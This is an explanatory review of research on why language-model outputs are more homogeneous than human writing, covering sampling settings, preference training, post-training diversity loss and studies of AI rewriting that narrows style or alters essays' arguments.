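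Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found that models' stories were consistently more alike than people's. They took 44 writing prompts from an online forum, along with short stories people had written in response, and gave the same prompts to ten models. An automated judge then chose which of two stories had a narrative more similar to that of a reference story. The judge agreed with human annotators 82% of the time.

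When the reference and one candidate came from the same model, the judge chose that candidate 80–90% of the time for most models. When people wrote both the reference and one candidate, the judge chose the human candidate only 30.8% of the time, usually picking a model's story instead.

Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest that the most capable models converge on a "mean" narrative. In the example of the ten commenters, the mean had half the squared error of a random sample. A model's story near the centre of what people write would likewise tend to be closer to any one person's story than another person's story would be.

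The two studies disagree less than they appear to. When Wilkens gave GPT-5 the same short request each time, its chapters were also more alike than human novels. The detailed prompts supplied differences that the forum prompts did not, much as different source texts do in rewriting. The studies also measured different things. Wilkens's embeddings covered content, form and style together, while Thennal D K and Hatzel compared narratives, so chapters with varied settings and voices could still share a plot. Giving the imaginary biographies to the models in the short-story study could separate these explanations.

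Asking a model for variety may not be enough without giving it new material. Thennal D K and Hatzel showed models the earlier stories and told them to write something as different as possible, but this did little to narrow the gap in variety between models and people.

### The average effect when people use AI

People who write with AI can reject its suggestions or add their own ideas, so its effect on their work may be smaller. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies and found that AI use made creative work slightly more homogeneous. According to *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026), the studies compared people working with AI to people working alone. Some studies measured similarity with embeddings and others with human ratings.

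*Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026) reports an average effect of d = 0.334, which means that average similarity was about a third of a standard deviation higher with AI. If the similarity scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a random score from the AI group would be higher than a random score from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

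The effect was stronger when people solved a defined problem, such as improving public transport, than when they did an open-ended exercise, such as listing uses for a paperclip. We therefore can't use the average to predict how much variety a particular rewriting tool will remove.

### How an average can miss a rare view

Suppose 98 of 100 comments support a plan and two propose an alternative. Two comments have a similarity of 0.80 if they share a view and 0.70 if they don't. Only 196 of the 4,950 pairs contain both views, so the average similarity is 0.796. If a system rewrites the two dissenting comments as support, the average rises to 0.800, a change that a little extra variation in wording could hide.

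The effective number of ideas also changes little, falling from 1.10 to 1, while a plain count falls from two to one. The clearest check is to list the rare views in the sources and look for each one in the output.

Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar problem in 750 AI answers to a request for a metaphor about time. About 80% compared time to a river, but many rare comparisons also appeared. They point out that a collection like this can have the same average similarity as one made up entirely of slight rewordings of a single idea. Most of the rare comparisons came from answers that listed several options, so they might have disappeared if the models had been limited to one option per answer.

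In teaching materials, average similarity can fall while rare types of problem remain scarce. When Tan and colleagues asked Gemini 3.5-Flash for 20 varied maths problems at a time, the average similarity fell to 0.342, slightly below the human figure of 0.347. Yet across the models they tested, prompts of this kind barely increased the share of problems in which students had to analyse reasoning or connect representations.

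*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) compared measures on collections whose diversity was known. Average distance between pairs did well on simulated data, but its correlation with the true diversity fell by about half on natural text. Several measures based on entropy, which is used to calculate the effective number, did better. None of the measures responded to only one aspect of diversity, so a change in any of their scores doesn't show which aspect changed.

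An average can also wrongly indicate that views have been lost. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) distinguishes variety between answers from the inclusion of several perspectives within one answer. Ten summaries of a debate may be nearly identical and still all report the same minority view.

Counting the views in a small sample can miss rare ones. If 2% of a large set of outputs contain a view, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. A researcher who compares 50 outputs with 1,000 sources could therefore report that a view was lost when it is still present in the full set of outputs.

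## How a language model comes to favour typical text

Answers from language models are often more alike than answers from people. The extra similarity comes from how people train models after teaching them to predict the next word, and from how they choose words using the models' probabilities. Next-word prediction does not itself require it.

### Predicting the next word

During its first and longest stage of training, a model reads real text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Its penalty at each position is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the word that came next. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty.

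Suppose that a sentence continues with "friend" in 90% of the training texts and "mate" in the other 10%. A model that gives "mate" a probability of 10% has an average penalty of 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.33. If it gives "mate" only 1%, the average penalty rises to 0.47. The true proportions give the lowest penalty, so this kind of training discourages a model from giving the less common word too little probability.

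If the model learned these proportions and a program sampled from them without changing them, one output in ten would contain "mate". The same applies to whole texts, because the probability of a text is the probability of its first word, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If all these probabilities were right, each text would appear as often as in the training data. A text that opens with slang would continue with slang as often as real texts do, so niche styles would stay intact.

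Most outputs would still be ordinary, because most text is. A large collection of outputs would be as varied as the training data, but the texts someone wants to combine may be more varied than that. For example, a tenth of the people commenting on a road proposal might want a railway instead, while only one in a thousand web pages about roads mentions the idea.

### Temperature and cut-offs

Most systems don't sample faithfully. The model first computes a score z for each word, and the program that generates the text divides the scores by a number called the temperature, τ, before turning them into probabilities:

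probability of word i = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour likely words, and as τ approaches 0 the program always picks the most likely word. Dividing the scores by τ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling. At τ = 0.5, for example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46. Dividing each by 0.46 gives the second column of the table.

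| Word | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1, top-p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 60% | 78% | 67% |
| Less common | 30% | 20% | 33% |
| Rare | 10% | 2% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature moves the output toward the commonest value, not the mean.

Small changes in each word's probability compound over a text. Suppose a niche style requires the less common of two options at five points, and that option has a probability of 30% each time. If the choices are independent, about one text in 400 has the style at τ = 1. At τ = 0.5, each probability falls to about 16%, and only about one text in 11,000 has it.

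The last column of the table shows the effect of a cut-off. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least p, and drops the rest. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely words. A low temperature makes the rare word less likely, but a cut-off can make it impossible. People use these settings because a model's vocabulary contains thousands of unsuitable words that each have a tiny probability, and choosing one of them can spoil a sentence.

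In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested several sampling settings on a model they had trained to write metaphors about five topics. At a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, the most common comparison for each topic appeared in an average of 39% of answers. This fell to 30% without the top-p cut-off and rose to 48% with a stricter cut-off of 0.7. The most common comparison changed between settings for only one of the five topics; for time, it was always a river. Sampling settings therefore explain some of the concentration, but much of it is already in the model's probabilities.

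### Averages inside the network

Language models do calculate averages, but of internal numbers rather than of words or opinions. Nearly all of them use a mechanism called attention, which brings information from earlier words to the position where the model is predicting the next one. The network represents each earlier word as a vector, or list of numbers, and calculates a weight for it according to its relevance. The weights add up to 1, and the result is a weighted average of the vectors:

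result = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

An average inside the network can lead to output that blends the source texts or output that follows only one of them. Suppose one text proposes a tram and another a bus, and the network represents these as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their equally weighted average is (0.5, 0.5). Later steps in the network could turn this into a 50% probability of "tram" and a 50% probability of "bus", and sampling would then choose one. They could also turn it into a high probability of "public transport", which blends the two.

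The weights can also be very uneven. The network calculates them from relevance scores with the same formula it uses for word probabilities, so scores of 10 and 0 give weights of about 0.99995 and 0.00005. The first vector then passes through almost unchanged.

This allows models to copy. Some attention components, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make the word that followed it more likely. If a source contains "reoccurring argument" and the model has just written "reoccurring", the induction heads raise the probability of "argument". A model can reproduce a whole phrase by repeating this step, even if the phrase never appeared in its training data. GPT-5.4 could therefore have kept the original wording when it tidied the break-up story.

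### Xie and Xie's argument from variance

Xie and Xie argue that generative models inevitably produce less variety than the real world. In one of their two tests, they asked ChatGPT to predict the 2004 incomes of 6,041 people from a long-running American survey. They first supplied only age, race and gender, then added occupation, and then added income in five earlier years. With only the first three details, the predictions varied far less than real incomes, because people with the same characteristics received nearly the same prediction. Adding more detail brought the spread of predictions closer to that of real incomes.

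Their other test, with 2,000 scientific abstracts, showed the same pattern in the average distance between embeddings.

To explain these results, Xie and Xie split the variance of the outputs into two parts:

total variance = variance between the groups' averages + average variance within groups

A group here is all the cases for which the model has the same information, such as people of the same age, race and gender. Adding detail divides the cases into smaller groups. Xie and Xie argue that this adds a lot of variance between groups and removes only a little within them, so total variance rises.

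But the two changes cancel exactly for a well-calibrated sampler, meaning one whose outputs in each group are distributed like the real cases. Suppose cashiers earn 20 or 40 thousand dollars and managers earn 60 or 80, with the four incomes equally common. The total variance is 500. A calibrated sampler that isn't given anyone's occupation draws from all four incomes, so its outputs also have a variance of 500. If it is given the occupations, the variance is 400 between the groups and 100 within them, which again adds up to 500.

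By contrast, the outputs of a system that always predicts the group average have a variance of 0 when it isn't given people's occupations, 400 when it is, and 500 once it has enough detail to identify each person's income. Xie and Xie's results resemble this pattern. They show that ChatGPT's outputs varied too little when it lacked detail, but not that detail increases the variance of generated text in general. The same reasoning applies to the abstracts, since the average cosine distance between embeddings of length 1 is a form of variance.

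The income test may also exaggerate the problem. Someone who asks for a prediction usually wants the best single guess, and an average is a sensible one. Asking for a random but realistic income would better test whether ChatGPT can reproduce the spread of incomes.

Xie and Xie's more basic argument is that a model must simplify, because human life varies endlessly and a model has a finite number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. This is true, but simplifying doesn't have to reduce variance. A bell curve has only two parameters, and one of them can be set to match any variance exactly.

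Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, proved a result that contradicts the claim of inevitability. They measured variety by the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical, C, and showed that:

|C(data) − C(model)| ≤ √(excess penalty)

The excess penalty is how far the model's average next-word penalty, added up over a whole answer, exceeds the lowest possible value. In the example of "friend" and "mate", two real continuations match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while two continuations from the model that gives "mate" only 1% match 98% of the time. The gap between these rates cannot exceed the square root of the excess penalty. Here the excess penalty is 0.14, so the limit is 0.38, and the gap is 0.16. As the excess penalty approaches zero, the gap must also approach zero.

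They then trained four small models on people's answers to three large surveys. Before this training, two answers from the same model matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers for three of the four models. With enough training data, the ratio came close to 1 for all four. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than human programmers, and training reduced their variety toward the human level. The proof covers models that learn to imitate a set of texts. It doesn't rule out lasting narrowness in models trained for a different goal, such as giving answers that raters like.

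### How preference training rewards familiar text

A model trained only to predict text is a base model. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. This usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to requests. Preference training often comes next. People or other models compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely.

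Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this step narrows the output because of typicality bias, people's tendency to prefer familiar text. They draw on findings in psychology that people like what they have seen before and tend to believe statements that are easy to read. Their model of a rater's score is:

score = true quality + α × ln(probability under the base model) + noise

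If α is positive, raters score typical answers higher than less typical ones of the same quality. To test for this preference, the researchers compared 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find the answer with the higher probability more helpful, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. Some of this preference may be for better writing, since equally correct answers can still differ in clarity.

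Preference training usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving too far from the starting model. With the base model as the starting point, the best solution under these assumptions is:

new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(true quality/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Among answers of equal quality, the last factor is the same, so only the power γ changes their proportions. If α = β, then γ is 2, and three equally good answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% end up with 78%, 20% and 2%. A temperature of 0.5 had the same effect on the three words in the table, but here the effect applies to whole answers and is part of the model. If α were zero, the three answers would keep their original proportions.

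Tülu 3 is a family of models whose developers released a version from each training stage. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that the diversity of its answers, defined as 100% minus their average similarity, fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after preference training. This drop includes the effect of instruction tuning, so it can't all be attributed to preference training without further evidence.

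The narrowing is partly reversible. Five separate requests for a joke about coffee all produced the same one, about coffee getting "mugged". Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, is to ask for five jokes at once, with the probability of each. Across creative writing tasks, this method's answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as answers to direct requests. It raised the diversity of the Tülu model after preference training from 5.3% to about 15%. The trained model therefore retained much of the base model's variety. Asking for several at once, without probabilities, produced more than half of the improvement in poems, stories and jokes.

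*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) finds that post-training made models' own writing more predictable but barely shifted their preferences toward such writing when they acted as judges. This is evidence against the idea that models with narrow output reward narrow writing, and so would increase the bias if they replaced human raters.

### Where convergence begins

Fortier and colleagues argue that the sameness starts in the base model, and that post-training reveals and amplifies it. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from four models in the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families at every stage of post-training. The average similarity between answers to the same prompt was already between 0.71 and 0.81 after instruction tuning, and rose to between 0.81 and 0.84 by the end of post-training.

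The OLMo models started at 0.79 and 0.81 and rose by less than 0.05, but the Tülu models started lower, at 0.71 and 0.73, and rose by about 0.09 during preference training. After instruction tuning, the Tülu models' answers were barely more alike than Schaeffer and colleagues' baseline of answers with different ideas, so preference training seems to have caused most of the convergence in these models.

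Fortier and colleagues also tested whether instruction tuning can create new favourites. They trained a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 ordinary examples and 30 metaphors, none about the five topics they planned to test. The trained model still had clear favourites for most topics, such as comparing time to a river and doubt to a shadow. These must have come from the base model, since the training examples didn't contain the comparisons either.

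Next, they added a single metaphor for each topic to the training examples. The metaphor appeared in 48–92% of answers when it was already the model's favourite, but in only 1–12% when it was the model's sixth most common. Metaphors comparing time to a sandwich or hope to ice cream never became common, even though the test prompt was the same as the training prompt.

Instruction tuning can introduce convergence as well as amplify it, although the researchers conclude that it can only amplify it. A niche expression that appears once in the training examples may have no effect, but repetition can turn it into a new cliché. The sandwich took hold once the training set contained five to seven copies of it, still less than 1% of the examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a larger case, in which two researchers traced a stock story pattern, involving the name Elias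 and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one model's post-training data.

The base models gave varied answers when the prompt was only the start of a sentence introducing a metaphor. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of it, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. In another test, they showed Llama three metaphors before asking for one about time, and river appeared in 82% of answers after well-known metaphors and 27% after less conventional ones. A model that predicted text perfectly would also predict a cliché after other clichés or a cheerful offer of help, so these results don't necessarily mean that base models are too narrow. One effect of post-training may be to keep the model permanently in the kind of context where clichés are likely.

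The opposing view is that preference training causes most of the loss of diversity. A study summarised in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* found that instruction tuning preserved diversity but preference training reduced it. After preference training, all of a model's answers to the same question had essentially the same meaning for 40–79% of the questions in one test.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) helps to explain why studies disagree. It compares versions of OLMo 3 that went through the same training stages with different data, and measures diversity of meaning on 15 tasks, including summarising and creative writing. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

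| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model receives rewards for correct answers. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by only two other models, and it lost most of its diversity at once. The Instruct version started from the tuned Think model but trained on examples from more sources. It regained a median of 40% of the lost diversity, but preference training then removed much of what it had regained. Versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of their diversity.

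Some of the lost variety was mistakes. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop in variety remained on one set of programming tasks and 83% on a test of following instructions. Wording didn't narrow in the same way as meaning. For creative writing, the Think version's diversity of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

These findings are consistent if many of the favourites come from the base model and post-training determines how strongly they dominate. Both OLMo versions lost more than 60% of the base model's variety, so a cliché's origin in the base model doesn't explain why it displaces the alternatives.

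### Why different models give similar answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put the same 100 open-ended prompts to more than 70 models in *Artificial Hivemind*, the study whose baseline Schaeffer and colleagues criticized. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers to a prompt was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared several phrases in their descriptions of a phone case, and two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a social media page.

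Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p sampling, which drops words much less likely than the most likely one. At a temperature of 2, 61% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that earlier human ratings had shown no gain in diversity from min-p, so its failure is weak evidence about other remedies. They found that asking models to write as a poet known for startling images reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but didn't significantly change the number of different ideas.

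Jiang and colleagues also did not collect human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a high share of river metaphors in the models' answers could partly reflect what people write. Agreement can also be desirable. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) explain that models should agree on a question with one correct answer but needn't when asked for a riddle. Rewriting can require both agreement and variety, as when an editor wants to keep the facts fixed and each writer's tone distinct.

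The cause of the similarity between models is uncertain because most developers keep their training data secret. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may use overlapping data or train on text from one another's models. Typicality bias could also make models more similar. If two models each give the same three answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, they choose the same answer 46% of the time. If preference training sharpens both sets of probabilities to 78%, 20% and 2%, they agree 65% of the time.

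But sharpening makes different models' answers more alike only if the models already favour the same answers. In Fortier and colleagues' tests with the cheerful opening, Llama usually compared time to a river, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 usually compared it to a thief. Further sharpening would make each model more repetitive, but Llama's answers would still differ from those of the other two.

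## Rewriting one text at a time

A model can change a text's style when rewriting it, even if it keeps the content. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in more than 880,000 texts. They tracked how varied online writing was before and after ChatGPT's release, then had models rewrite human-written texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026.

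### Online writing before and after ChatGPT

Sourati and colleagues collected 318,490 stories from a Reddit writing forum, 379,583 articles from the local news site Patch, and 80,238 computer science abstracts from the preprint server arXiv. All three collections begin in January 2018, but the news articles end in November 2023 and the others a year later. They scored the complexity of each text using five features, such as how many words occur only once and how far apart grammatically linked words are, and calculated how much the scores varied each month.

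ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could have caused a sudden drop in variance, a gradual decline, or both. The researchers also used a detector called Binoculars to estimate the share of AI-written texts in each month, and tested whether this share helped predict variance in later months.

| Texts | Sudden change at release | Change in trend afterwards | AI share predicts later variance |
|---|---|---|---|
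| Reddit stories | Not significant (p = 0.10) | Downward (p < 0.001) | Yes (p = 0.002) |
| Patch news | Drop (p < 0.001) | Downward (p = 0.049) | Not significant (p = 0.11) |
| arXiv abstracts | Not significant (p = 0.70) | Downward (p < 0.001) | Yes (p = 0.036) |

The trend turned downward in all three collections, but dropped suddenly only in the news articles. A second prediction test, which allowed for more complicated relationships, also found a link for the stories and abstracts but not for the news articles.

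The prediction tests are fragile because they use little data. The Reddit test predicted each month from the previous 20 months of both series, so it had to estimate about 40 coefficients from about 60 months of data. The Patch series was even shorter, so its non-significant result is weak evidence that AI had no effect. A significant result shows only that one series helps forecast another, not that it causes the changes. For example, the variance of the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT, so something else was making them more alike.

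### The same texts before and after rewriting

Sourati and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each text with its own rewrite. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts, all written before ChatGPT's release. One prompt asked the model to rephrase the text, and another asked for the best syntax and grammar.

This gave 12 combinations of model, prompt and collection. The variance of the complexity scores fell significantly in ten of them. The reported falls range from 21% to 50%, although the smallest works out at about 18%. The other two changes were not significant: variance fell by 16% when Gemini rephrased the stories and rose by 23% when Llama corrected the grammar of the abstracts. The researchers compared the spread of all the originals with the spread of all the rewrites, as Hotelling had recommended for firms, so the falls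 can't result from selecting unusual texts.

The effect was less consistent in four other collections, where 13 of 24 tests showed a significant fall in variance. Variance fell by 23–58% in speeches from the US Congress with every model and prompt tested. But GPT-3.5 left the variance of students' stream-of-consciousness essays almost unchanged, and none of the six tests on people's reactions to news stories showed a significant change. Those reactions came from only 57 writers, which may be too few to detect a difference.

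The rewrites also seemed to keep the originals' meaning. Sourati and colleagues measured the similarity between the embeddings of each original and its rewrite, and 87% of the scores were above 0.95. Four of the researchers compared 20 stories with their rewrites and rated their similarity in meaning at an average of 2.97 out of 3.

### Cues to who wrote a text

People's word choices give weak clues about their age, politics and personality. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict such traits from original texts, then ran them on the rewrites. The table gives the programs' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. The last column shows the share of their advantage over random guessing that was lost after rewriting.

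| Trait | Originals | Rewrites | Guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The scores fell by only about 0.06 on average, but the programs had not been much better than guessing to begin with.

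If rewriting shifts every text's style in the same direction, it could cause these losses even if the differences between writers survive, as it could when matching rewrites to their originals. For example, if a program labels anyone who uses fewer than five contractions as older, removing four contractions from every text will make many young writers look older. The programs' errors fit this explanation, since after rewriting the programs more often labelled writers as older, male or Democratic, including writers who were none of these. A program trained on the rewrites might recover some of the lost accuracy, but Sourati and colleagues trained theirs only on the originals.

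The researchers also checked links between writers' traits and the kinds of words they used. Women used more words for negative emotions than men did in the original texts, and this difference shrank by almost two-thirds in the rewrites. The link between neuroticism and these words did not weaken. Some of the links that the researchers count as lost had barely changed. For example, the correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell from 0.064 to 0.055 and was no longer statistically significant.

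*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* found that rewriting weakens traces of a writer's native language. It used three prompts, ranging from light proofreading to a full improvement in fluency, but averaged the results over all three, so they don't show how much proofreading alone removes these traces.

### Shift and spread in newer models

GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro are several generations old. In March 2026, van Nuenen ran a similar test with more recent models, using the set of 300 personal stories that includes the break-up story. The table shows how many standard deviations the average of a typical style feature moved, and how many of the 58 features became less varied.

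| Model | Average shift when asked to improve | Features with lower variance | Average shift when also asked to keep the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 60% | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 78% | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 74% | 0.97 |

The shift was much larger than the loss of spread. Claude reduced variance by a median of 26%, which left the standard deviation at about 86% of its original size. In the same texts, it moved the average feature by well over one standard deviation. A reader comparing Claude's rewrites with the originals would therefore notice that they all sounded more polished before noticing that they were more alike. Across the three models, commas rose from about eight per story to 13, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%.

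Asking the models to "rewrite" the stories instead of "improve" them made little difference to the shift. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the models choose their words, had little effect either.

In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) tested whether the organization of an argument also becomes more uniform. They had GPT-5-mini revise 1,375 student essays in three ways and GPT-5 score the originals and revisions on five qualities. The table shows how the variance of each score changed.

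| Quality | "Improve" | Strengthen the argument | Rewrite "in your own way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of perspectives | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

The essays became more cohesive and more similar in cohesion. When the prompt only asked for improvement, the average score of the least cohesive third rose from 2.09 out of 5 to 4.07, and that of the most cohesive third rose from 3.49 to 4.12. Teachers may welcome this, since few students want badly connected paragraphs. But GPT-5 may also give about 4 to any fluent text, which would hide differences that a person could see.

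The average originality of the 34 essays with the most original structures fell from 2.86 to 2.05, while that of the least original essays rose. Some of this is probably ordinary regression toward the mean, but the variance among all the essays also fell, so their originality did converge.

The instruction mattered most for depth of argument. The prompt to strengthen the argument, which also asked for counterarguments and better logical connections, made the essays differ more from one another in depth than the originals had.

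The wider spread in perspectives is less encouraging than it looks. The score measures how many viewpoints an essay discusses and how well it combines them. The originals averaged only 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1, so their scores had little room to differ. An essay can also discuss more viewpoints while taking the same position as the others.

### How meaning can change when similarity is high

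Sourati and colleagues' similarity scores suggest that rewriting leaves meaning almost unchanged. Abdulhai and colleagues reached a very different conclusion from the 86 student essays on self-driving cars. The students wrote the essays in 2021 and revised them by hand after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to compare the models' revisions with the students'.

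The models replaced far more of the vocabulary than the students did. On a measure of change in the mix of words, where 0 means no change, the students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which altered meaning the least of the three models, averaged 0.48 when asked for a general revision, and many of GPT-5-mini's revisions scored above 0.7. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%.

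Some revisions changed the argument. One student supported self-driving cars after listing several objections, including lost income in other industries and situations in which a car can't decide what to do. GPT-5-mini's general revision reduced these objections to an admission that the technology was "imperfect". Asking only for grammar corrections can also change a conclusion, as happened when Claude Haiku corrected the essay that ended "perhaps America is not ready".

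The models received the expert's comments along with the grammar request. Those comments could also concern content, so the models may have been trying to follow both. But Abdulhai and colleagues report that the models made larger changes without the comments. A more serious limit is that they illustrate the altered conclusions with examples, which don't show how often correcting grammar changes a text's conclusion.

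The two studies conflict partly because an embedding represents a whole text, while a conclusion may depend on a few words. Deleting "perhaps" from a long essay barely changes its embedding. Sourati and colleagues' raters read only Reddit stories, which rarely have a thesis to reverse.

A similarity of 0.95 can also be a larger change than it sounds. If two embeddings have length 1 and a similarity of s, the distance between them is:

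distance = √(2 × (1 − s))

A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of 0.32. If two students' essays on the same question typically have a similarity of 0.85, which is a distance of 0.55, then a rewrite that scores 0.95 is more than half as far from its source as another student's essay would be. Sourati and colleagues don't report how similar unrelated texts were, so we can't tell how large a change 0.95 represents in their collections.

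Van Nuenen does give such a baseline. Random pairs of stories had a similarity of 0.22, while GPT-5.4's rewrites had an average similarity to their originals of 0.90, and the other two models' rewrites scored about 0.85. Each rewrite was clearly still about the same events as its source. Similarly, when developers have models rephrase web pages to make training data, the collection can stay varied in subject if each output keeps the subject of its own page, even if the style narrows.

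Similarity scores also don't measure the direction of a change. If every essay moves slightly toward support for self-driving cars, each will still resemble its original, but the collection will have become more favourable. Abdulhai and colleagues' plots can detect such a shift because they show every essay before and after revision. However, the plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to the two along which the texts differ most, which can make a shared shift look larger than it is.

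Their experiment with 100 writers is weaker evidence about editing, because the heavy users, who more often took no side, had the model generate roughly 40% or more of their text. That is closer to having a model write an essay than revise one. The heavy users considered their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote unaided.

### Where the texts end up

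If models pulled everything toward an average of their training data, simple texts would become more complex and complex texts simpler. *Domain Regeneration* (Ju, Blix and Williams, 2025) tested this with millions of texts. Models received the first 256 words of a Wikipedia article or the first 180 words of a news story and wrote the rest. For the third source, a forum where people explain things simply, the models received only the question.

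Ju and colleagues compared the results with the human texts on five measures of complexity, such as reading level and the number of different grammatical structures in a sentence. For the main Llama models, the spread was narrower than in the human texts in 14 of the 15 combinations of measure and collection. The long tail of unusually complex examples became shorter in nine of the 12 cases where the human texts had one. Such a tail would include rare structures like English sentences that begin with a whole clause, such as "That she left surprised him".

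On average, Wikipedia articles, which were already fairly complex, became more complex on most measures, while the simple explanations tended to become simpler or stay about the same. The models appear to exaggerate what is typical of each kind of text. This makes texts within each collection more alike, but it can preserve or even widen the differences between collections. However, these models were writing new text from an opening or a question, and a finished source would have constrained them more.

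Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared human texts edited by models with texts written entirely by models. They had three models edit about 1,000 human texts, using 31 prompts and three levels of change (light, medium and heavy), which produced 273,420 edited versions for analysis. They measured 14 features of style in every text.

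The edited texts remained closer to human writing than to generated text. Given a randomly chosen edited text and generated text, a simple classifier could tell which was which 98% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Given an edited text and a human one, it was right 80% of the time. Generated texts had a much more varied vocabulary than human ones, but editing increased variety only slightly.

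This is good evidence against treating an edited text as a diluted version of a generated one. Editing still leaves detectable traces, since a detector that read the full texts could distinguish edited from human writing 97% of the time. Shan and colleagues measured how far the texts shifted and how easily a classifier could separate them, but not whether the edited texts had become more alike.

Inoshita and colleagues found the opposite pattern for the organization of essays. After GPT-5-mini improved the student essays, their average scores were more than twice as far from the originals' as from those of essays the model wrote from scratch. Both results can be true, because a model asked to improve a weak argument may reorganize it along familiar lines while keeping many of the student's sentences, and Shan and colleagues' features would mostly measure the sentences.

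Rewriting also doesn't always shift style in the same direction. In Shan and colleagues' tests, editing consistently lowered the share of content words, such as nouns and verbs. Van Nuenen found that rewriting lowered the share of function words, such as "the" and "of", which implies a higher share of content words. The studies used different models, prompts and kinds of text, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results. One of Shan and colleagues' three editors, GPT-OSS-120B, made the distribution of words more even, although editing made it less even overall.

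### Asking a model to keep the writer's voice

Telling a model to preserve the author's voice only partly works. When Van Nuenen asked the three models to improve the stories "while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone", the average shift fell by 32%, but 85% of the features still moved in the same direction as before. The exceptions were contractions and sentence length. GPT-5.4 and Claude had removed contractions and lengthened sentences, but with the new prompt their rewrites had slightly more contractions and slightly shorter sentences than the originals.

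The prompt more than halved the changes in emotional vocabulary and word length, but it reduced the changes in first-person pronouns and the share of function words by only 10–15%. Van Nuenen suggests that instructions are better at stopping a model from adding things than at stopping it from removing them. A writer who uses such a prompt to keep a plain, talkative style might therefore get a revision that is less flowery than it would otherwise be but still sounds less like speech than the original.

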